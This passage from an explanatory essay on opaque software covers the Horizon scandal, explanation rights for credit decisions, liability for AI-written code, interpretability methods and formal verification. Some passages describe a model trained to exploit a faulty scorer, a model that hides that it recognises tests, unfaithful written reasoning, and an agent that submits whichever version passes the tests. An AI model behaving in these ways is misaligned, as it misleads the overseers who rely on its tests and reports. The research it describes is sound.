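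The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites Paul Marshall's argument that the recommendation rested on two false beliefs: that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of those errors. The Post Office had asked for the repeal, and its Horizon prosecutions began the year the repeal took effect.

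In principle, a defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution then had to prove that it had worked. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence she needed. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that Seema Misra went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

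Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, says around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Totals vary partly because bodies other than the Post Office also brought cases. The subpostmasters proved in a civil case in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable, after the Post Office had spent more than £100 million resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, and by 30 September 2026 about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

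A program that is nearly always right can still produce poor evidence. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the program gets 99.99% of them right but shows a false shortfall in the rest. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 subpostmasters a year also steal, half of the people with shortfalls are innocent. A judge who trusts the program because it is 99.99% accurate is using the wrong figure, since only accounts with shortfalls come to court.

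Horizon was ordinary source code written by people, and Fujitsu's engineers could find and repair faults in it, though they may not have understood the whole program. The opacity that mattered in court was mostly the kind Burrell called secrecy. Horizon is therefore poor evidence about the dangers of learned code, but it shows that an explanation in the supplier's files does not help a defendant who can't get it. The supplier of a trained model might have no explanation to give, even if it were willing to disclose everything.

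### Reform by autumn 2026

The presumption appears to have survived unchanged into October 2026. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 several peers proposed bringing back section 69, and in March they proposed a narrower version. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti's new clause would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Reliability would then have needed proof only when it was really in dispute. She withdrew the clause because the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the courts handle cases.

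The committee that writes those rules approved a draft in May for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its members were worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft was modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged.

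Ministers from both main parties have objected that almost every prosecution uses some computer evidence, so a stricter rule would cause long delays. A reform need not cover all such evidence, which weakens the objection. The ministry itself suggested leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that those countries' criminal courts still function.

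The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the scandal on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This is a fair point, because a Post Office witness could have sworn that Horizon worked, and courts did not always ask for much under section 69. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. But the defence could have questioned the Post Office witness, and would have had a better argument for seeing Fujitsu's records. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how anyone could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system, and a reform that does not answer that question would help few defendants.

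Learned code also raises the question of what counts as proof. PROBabLE Futures (2025), in a response to the ministry, proposes three levels of scrutiny, the strictest for complex systems whose results are probabilities. In America, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a draft Rule 707, under which a party could support machine-generated evidence with studies showing a low rate of error. That would allow evidence from opaque systems, as long as someone had tested them. By May 2026 the committee had decided to study the draft further before acting.

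### What a refused applicant can demand in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company, had rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't provide it, citing trade secrets. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

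On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-203/22, that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, since most people could follow neither. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights.

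A lender can give the kind of answer the court suggested without understanding its model. Suppose a neural network rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month. The lender runs her application again with higher incomes, and the network accepts it at €1,950. The lender can now truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €150 more a month, which she may find useful. But she still won't know why €1,950 was enough, and the network might reject her again at €2,100, because training does not guarantee that a higher income always helps. A different postcode might also have got her the loan, but the lender may prefer to mention only income.

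The ruling therefore doesn't bar opaque models, but it makes them harder to defend. The words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible but false account of what the model did. But an applicant has no way to check, and researchers disagree about how accurately such explanations describe a model's behavior. The right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The court closed one loophole in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

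The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Under Article 13, a developer must make its system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks, and any features that help explain its output. A developer can probably meet most of this with good test results and documentation, even if nobody can explain the parameters.

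Article 86 gives the person affected the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the AI system's part in it and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the privacy law, it also covers decisions in which a human took part. But a bank could comply by stating that a model scored the applicant 540, that the bank's minimum was 600, and that a clerk confirmed the refusal. A court may insist on more, since the explanation has to be meaningful, but no ruling has yet settled how much.

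The Digital Omnibus, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed provisions include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk under the postponed rules, so applicants will probably have to wait for it too.

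### American lenders and their models

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually considered, so "Your score was too low" is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving these reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

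Read literally, this bars any model whose reasons a lender can't find. In practice, lenders calculate afterwards which inputs lowered the score most, and the official commentary on the regulation leaves them some choice of method. One method compares the applicant with people who only just qualified, and another compares her with all applicants. The two can disagree even for a simple scorecard:

| | Length of credit history | Existing debt |
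|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 18 | 32 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 35 |

Compared with people who just qualified, she loses 8 points on credit history and 12 on debt, so the lender names debt as the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she loses 20 on credit history and 15 on debt, so the lender names credit history. Both answers are accurate for the same scorecard. With a neural network, the lender also has to choose a comparison, and has to estimate how much each input contributed, which is easy to read off a scorecard.

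Bank supervisors ask for a different kind of explanation, one that a bank's own experts can use. In guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have each important model examined by competent people independent of its developers. These examiners were to judge whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to do this even for models whose suppliers kept the code secret.

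The guidance allowed banks to use opaque models but made them more burdensome to use. An examiner can check a scorecard's design by asking why each factor earns its points. She can't do this with a neural network, so the bank had to test it more, monitor it more closely or limit its use more tightly. The regulators appear to have replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with more flexible guidance that doesn't cover generative AI. If so, supervisors have less specific guidance for the models that are hardest to examine.

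### Judging systems by their results

Some critics of these duties would rather judge a system by what it does. Alex John London's case for careful testing of medical treatments applies to loans too, and the need to detect discrimination is another reason to look at results. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 45% from another, although people in both repay equally often. It truthfully tells each refused applicant that her credit history is too short. Nobody could tell from one letter that anything was wrong, but an auditor with the totals would see it at once without having to understand the model.

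Results are hard to measure. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. Averages also hide rare errors. A regulator who had judged Horizon by the share of accounts it got right would probably have been satisfied, and subpostmasters would still have gone to prison because of its errors.

Tests of results are therefore a good way to decide whether a lender may use a model at all, but an individual needs a way to contest her own case. One way is to give her an explanation. Another is to require the bank to have a person review her documents and decide again, which may give her a correct decision even if nobody can explain the first one. This works for loans, where the reviewer can check her income and debts. It works less well for a fraud warning based on patterns in millions of transactions,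 which no reviewer could assess without the model.

### Who pays when unread code fails

When a company's software causes harm, the company can rarely avoid responsibility by saying that no person wrote the words or the code. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong advice about refunds. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and rejected its argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

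Claims for negligence are less certain. A court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and if most developers let AI review their code, a supplier that does the same looks careful enough. Courts can still find a common practice careless. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios, although few tugs had them. But a claimant would also have to show that a human reviewer would probably have caught the fault, which is hard to prove when no human has read the program.

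Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused her harm, but not that anyone was at fault. It therefore makes no difference whether a person or an AI agent wrote the faulty code, or whether anyone reviewed it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market from December 2026.

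If the claimant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the harm once she has shown that it is likely. Under the directive, a manufacturer may therefore lose if it can't explain its product, whereas a subpostmaster lost her case when she could not explain Horizon's figures. In the cost model above, this raises s, the operator's share of the loss, and so makes understanding worth more. A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that no existing scientific or technical knowledge would have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded this defence. Courts will have to decide whether the defence protects the maker of a model that nobody yet knows how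 to inspect, but it should not protect a company that chose not to read its source code.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover a refused loan, a false accusation, or money a business loses in an outage. A proposed companion law on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault in some of these cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

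A business that buys unreviewed software therefore depends mainly on its contract. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* uses StrongDM's factory as an example and asks who would be liable if an agent's subtle error broke a customer's access controls: the three engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. For the customer, the obvious answer is the seller, because the seller signed the contract and chose the process. But software contracts usually limit what the seller must pay, and the terms for AI-built products are nearly identical to those sellers used when engineers wrote and reviewed the code.

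A customer could ask how the seller had built the product, but the answer would be hard to use because no standard exists for how high a satisfaction score should be or how different the agents that test the code should be from those that write it. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller might one day offer a warranty tied to its test scenarios. The warranty could promise, for example, that a dismissed employee loses access within a minute, and provide a fixed payment if that doesn't happen. The customer could then claim the payment without finding the faulty line of code. According to Stanford, no seller has yet offered such a warranty, partly because investors would see it as taking on liability voluntarily and insurers have no category for software that nobody has reviewed.

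## How far understanding can be recovered

A warranty like the one Stanford Law School describes would compensate a customer without anyone finding the fault, but the engineers who keep the product running would still have to find it. If the fault is in a trained model, they need interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it is in source code, they can ask an AI model to explain the code.

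### Breaking a model's activity into features

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its units takes a value, and researchers can record all of these values. They are hard to interpret because one unit usually responds to several unrelated things. The small network described earlier, for example, represented fur, wheels and writing with only two units.

Suppose a researcher knows the three patterns in that network and records the values 0.5 and 0.87. Fur (1, 0) plus wheels (−0.5, 0.87) gives these values. But so do two parts fur, two parts wheels and one part writing, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Researchers settle such cases by assuming only a few features are present at a time, so they would choose fur and wheels.

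In a real model nobody has the list of patterns, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find one. It describes the recorded values with a few features from a very long list and rebuilds the values from that description. Training adjusts the list until the rebuilt values come close to the originals. Researchers then look at the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a name such as "Texas". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

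### Linking features into a circuit

A circuit is the series of steps by which features lead from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly added "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital, or memorised the answer from similar sentences.

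The researchers traced a substitute for the model, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model. In it, 30 million features replace the layers that process information at each word. The researchers copied the model's attention, which moves information between words, without explaining it. Where the features failed to reproduce the original values, the researchers added the difference back as an unexplained error.

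They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others by multiplying its activity by the strength of its connection to each one. In an invented example, a Texas feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature for answering "Austin" contributes 0.8. The researchers dropped the small contributions and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Dallas also had a direct connection to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

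Because the diagram describes the substitute, the researchers checked it by changing features in the real model:

| Change | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

They found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The answer "Sacramento" is the best evidence for a separate Texas step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain it. The researchers had also named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not fit the names to the results.

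For this one sentence, people could explain the answer, predict what a change would do, and make the change. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in these, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. An experienced person usually needs one or two hours to understand a diagram, and longer to test it. An engineer in the audit proposed earlier, who has four hours to explain one operation, could trace one word of a model's answer but would probably learn little from it.

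Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for models that anyone can download. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Google model that accepts pictures, and still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

Independent tests give reason to doubt the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features and tested four autoencoder designs on it. In the more realistic version of the test, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features.

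The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These constrained versions did about as well as ordinary ones, even when features were edited to change a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). One version could still turn each pattern by up to 37 degrees, so it had some room to learn. Still, the result means a successful edit shows only that a feature carries the right information, and the model may not use that feature at all.

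### Reading intermediate steps as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) presented a much quicker method, the Jacobian lens. It turns the activity in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later.

To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in one layer would affect the last layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers for each layer, called J. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens is then one line:

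```
word scores = W × J × h
```

Here h is the list of values in the layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every word.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with two larger models. These figures can't be compared with the "quarter" from 2025, because the researchers chose prompts whose hidden step they already knew.

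The lens misses a great deal. The patterns it can describe with a couple of dozen words never account for more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity, and much routine behaviour doesn't depend on them. For example, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Training might make harmful behaviour routine in the same way, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model.

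Outsiders have since found other gaps. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, shows that the lens favours patterns with consistent effects. The lens averages effects across texts, so if a pattern makes "yes" more likely in half of them and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, however strongly it influences each answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the lens mainly shows single words or pieces of words, so a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or something else.

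Anyone who uses the lens to monitor a model also has to decide which words to look for, and could miss a behaviour by choosing the wrong ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the lens to a model built to study how a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper measures how well the lens's scores for several word lists, including one from Anthropic, identify this behaviour.

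### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's 2025 essay is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. He set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He was encouraged by an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with interpretability tools. He also worried that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready.

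A common objection is that larger models take more work to understand. This is true when the method is to list a model's features. If a small model contains a billion concepts, a list of 30 million features covers only 3% of them, and larger models contain more concepts. The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, which needs only one table per layer.

Researchers can also have AI do some of the explaining, but its explanations may be wrong. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) checks AI-written explanations of two kinds of analysis against the underlying data and confirms 59 of 68 statements for one and 56 of 61 for the other. About one statement in nine is unconfirmed, and the people who need such explanations are usually the least able to tell which ones.

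Repairs have had some success. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that others had deliberately trained to score well on a faulty scoring system. The model tended to end poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the features connected with the scoring system, the probability of this verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. Suppressing the features also stopped the model from recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup, although most of the influence on this answer came through other paths.

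In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on its principles when interrupted and asked to. Its reports became more honest even without interruptions, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed 176 word patterns related to ethics, the score rose back to 0.22. They could therefore say roughly how the training had worked, which Tesla's engineers probably can't do when they retrain a driving model. On a second test, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement.

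Anthropic may not meet its target, and even success would fall short of understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what caused it. An engineer with Amodei's MRI might likewise learn that a model tends to deceive its users without being able to explain why or predict what else a repair would change. The model would be safer to use but remain opaque in the sense used here.

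### What a model writes about its reasoning

Asking a model to explain itself takes much less work than tracing its circuits, but the explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model added 36 and 59. One group of features produced an estimate near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

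The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to do sums through whatever changes to its parameters gave right answers. Training did not require its explanations to match its calculations, so its wrong explanation need not have been a lie.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is usually better evidence. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of the calculation. Even so, a model can leave out things that influenced it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the hints in Anthropic's experiment. It can also invent steps. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model worked backwards from a target answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

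Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its models had become less monitorable, meaning that it was harder for a reader to detect misbehaviour from their reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes comparing selected written steps with circuits traced inside the model, though this check can be no more reliable than the traced circuits.

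### AI that explains old source code

Source code is easier to explain because a model can process the same text that an engineer reads. Explanations are most needed for programs in languages such as COBOL, which dates from 1959. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL programs, and many of the people who know the language have retired.

In 2025 Fangjian Lei and colleagues used a pair of AI agents to explain 14 open-source COBOL projects, some with files too long for a model to read at once. The project-level explanations conveyed the purpose and functions of 82% of the projects the researchers selected. The figure would probably be lower for a bank, whose systems tend to be far larger than open-source COBOL projects. In 2024 a team led by Colin Diggs of MITRE, an American research organisation, had models write comments for code in two other old languages. The comments were mostly accurate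 and useful, although the models had more trouble with mainframe assembly language. None of the automatic measures the team tried was a good guide to a comment's quality, so a person still had to judge it.

Companies have reported larger projects but provided less evidence. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an AI tool at Morgan Stanley had reviewed nine million lines of old code that year and saved developers 280,000 hours. The tool turns the code into plain-English descriptions that developers can use to write a modern version. Reading nine million lines once at 400 lines an hour would take 22,500 hours, so the bank's estimate must include much more than reading time. The bank did not publish how often the descriptions were wrong.

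A translation is easier to check than a description, because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs. Rangeet Pan and colleagues found that models available in 2023 translated correctly between modern languages in only 2.1% to 47.3% of cases, depending on the model. The Bun port shows how much translation has improved since then, though its agents could also check their work against a strict compiler and a very large test suite.

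Two lines of COBOL show what an explanation can miss:

```
05  BATCH-NO  PIC 9(3).
    ADD 1 TO BATCH-NO.
```

The first line reserves room for a three-digit number, and the second adds 1 to it. A model could correctly explain that the program counts batches. A careful explanation would also point out that after 999 a COBOL program will typically drop the extra digit and store 000, whereas an ordinary Java integer would go on to 1000. But these lines don't show whether the programmer wanted the count to start again or never expected a thousand batches. Someone who asks a model for the reason may get a plausible guess, which is worse than no answer if it stops her from asking the people who run the warehouse.

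### Explanations that nobody asks for

Despite these limits, AI could leave much ordinary software better understood than before. In the cost model above, reading the online shop's million lines cost $250,000, and understanding them saved an expected $100,000. If AI explanations let engineers reach the same understanding for $50,000, the expected savings would exceed the cost. As explanations get cheaper, more old programs become worth studying, including many whose authors left decades ago.

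Explanations take much less work to produce with AI, but an engineer still has to read, check and remember them. Companies can also use the time saved to ship more code. The argument therefore depends on whether people ask for explanations or, if they don't, whether being able to get one at any time is good enough.

An explanation on demand is often enough for repairs. If a program fails at night and an engineer can get a correct explanation of the faulty part within minutes, it matters little that she knew nothing about that part the day before. But to prevent a failure, somebody has to ask the right question before anything goes wrong. An engineer who knows the code might think of such a question unprompted, for example the one about interrupted updates at NATS. A team can also have a model look for such questions routinely, but then somebody has to decide which of its warnings matter.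 A program that can be explained on demand is easier to repair than a truly opaque one, but it is no better supervised until someone asks.

Opaque models can also help people understand things other than software, as the American law professors Nicholson Price and Arti Rai argued in *Clearing Opacity through Machine Learning* (2021). They pointed out that most of the debate is about the models' own opacity, although much of what the models describe, such as human biology, is opaque too. Scientists can study a model that predicts well to find out what patterns it has learned. In 2018, Google researchers reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. The result showed them that there was a difference to look for, though not what it was.

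If scientists find such explanations, they reduce what Zittrain called intellectual debt, though the software that prompted the search may remain just as opaque. Price and Rai saw secrecy as a major obstacle, because companies often have commercial reasons to withhold their models and data, and outside scientists can learn little from a model they aren't allowed to examine. They proposed using innovation policy to encourage disclosure.

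## Checking what code does without understanding it

Engineers can judge a program by what it does, even when understanding it would take too much work or nobody knows how to understand it. They can test it, prove that it always has a certain property, or put a simple program around it that blocks dangerous results. These methods require someone to know what the program should do, but not how it works inside.

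### How much testing can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An engineer who has seen n tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is good enough for many purposes. A team that runs 3,000 tests an hour for a day, or 72,000 in total, without a failure can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 24,000.

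Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The whole fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the test would require.

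More test equipment does not solve the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. The wait is much shorter only for systems that act rarely and run quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is about 16 months.

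Engineers also repair the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers will hardly ever see such a fault, but if a million people use the program all the time, it will cause about 200 errors a year.

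Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for someone who knows nothing about a program except its record. If it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who expects it to run for a million hours without failing needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a driving model completes 3,000 test trips without a failure, 30 of them in snow. The bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for all trips but about 10% for trips in snow, because only 30 tests count towards the latter. In a city where half of all trips are in snow, the model could fail on about 5% of all trips, 50 times the 0.1% bound.

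The bound also fails when somebody uses the same tests to select or adjust the program. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If a coding agent writes 60 different versions that are all this bad and submits whichever passes, it has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes. This can happen even if the agent doesn't read the tests, as with StrongDM's private scenarios. The remedy is to use new tests for the final version, and to discard them if they lead to further changes.

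Any repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours starts again at zero with each new version.

### How a proof works

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought of testing. Engineers call the method formal verification. Here it is for a program that finds the largest number in a list:

```
specification   for any list with at least one number, the result
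                (a) is in the list
                (b) is at least as large as every number in the list

program         m = first number in the list
                for each number x in the list:  if x > m then m = x
                return m

invariant       m is in the list, and is at least as large as
                every number checked so far
```

A person first writes the specification, which defines a correct result but not how to find it. A person or an AI model then writes the program. The proof relies on the invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. It is true at the start, when m is the first number and the loop has checked nothing. If it is true before the loop checks x, it is also true afterwards, because m was already at least as large as x or has just become x. By the end, the loop has checked every number, so the invariant guarantees both parts of the specification,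 however many numbers there are.

A computer then checks the proof. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. People do have to trust the checker, but experts can examine it because it is small. Lean (2026) lists several independent checkers that other people can run on the same proof. Tools such as Dafny, and Verus for Rust programs, leave more of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which saves work but means trusting a larger program.

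For decades, few companies could afford such proofs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built the original proof, reported in 2009 that it had taken about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. At $100 an hour, 20 person-years cost $4 million, or $460 per line of code, while reading a line once costs about 25 cents at the rate used earlier.

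### Proofs written by AI

Proofs suit AI models well because a wrong attempt does no harm. The checker rejects it, and the model can use the error message to try again.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) gave general-purpose models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, usually with five attempts per task. Most tasks involved a single function, and real systems were harder. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), a specialised agent proved 12 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, about memory management in Linux, while earlier methods proved between 2 and 10. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many complex steps alone but needed an expert to guide the project. As late as March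 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described two reasoning models that recognised a typical seL4 theorem but misused the specialised command needed to prove it.

By July, some very hard proofs no longer required an expert. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris and had Claude Code write new ones. Iris is a framework for proofs about programs whose tasks run at the same time and share memory, which makes them prone to race conditions like the one at NATS. The agent proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. The human proofs were public, so the agent may have learned from them. Kan and colleagues answer that its proofs differ from the published ones, except for trivial lemmas. The agent also proved 72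 lemmas for an unfinished Lean version of Iris, although proofs of similar lemmas existed in the original.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them and a correct specification for 57%. Given both, it could write an acceptable proof for only 14%, and it completed all three steps for 7%. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they had derived from the benchmark. The typical proof cost $1.20 and the whole set $1,792.

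Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that built the verifier. Their result also isn't comparable with the 14%, because their agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, while the 14% counts single attempts without feedback. So they also ran the benchmark's own proof task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. The published answers may have been in its training data, but the gap suggests that much of the improvement comes from letting a model correct its mistakes.

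These problems are short and come with specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well the method will work on customers' programs, for which someone has to write specifications from scratch. Large programs rarely get a proof. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000 and that nobody had proved correct.

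### Trusting a program that nobody has read

Ten AI agents have also written a complete working program in Lean and proved theorems about it. The program is a version of zlib, which is widely used to compress data. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data below a size limit returns the original.

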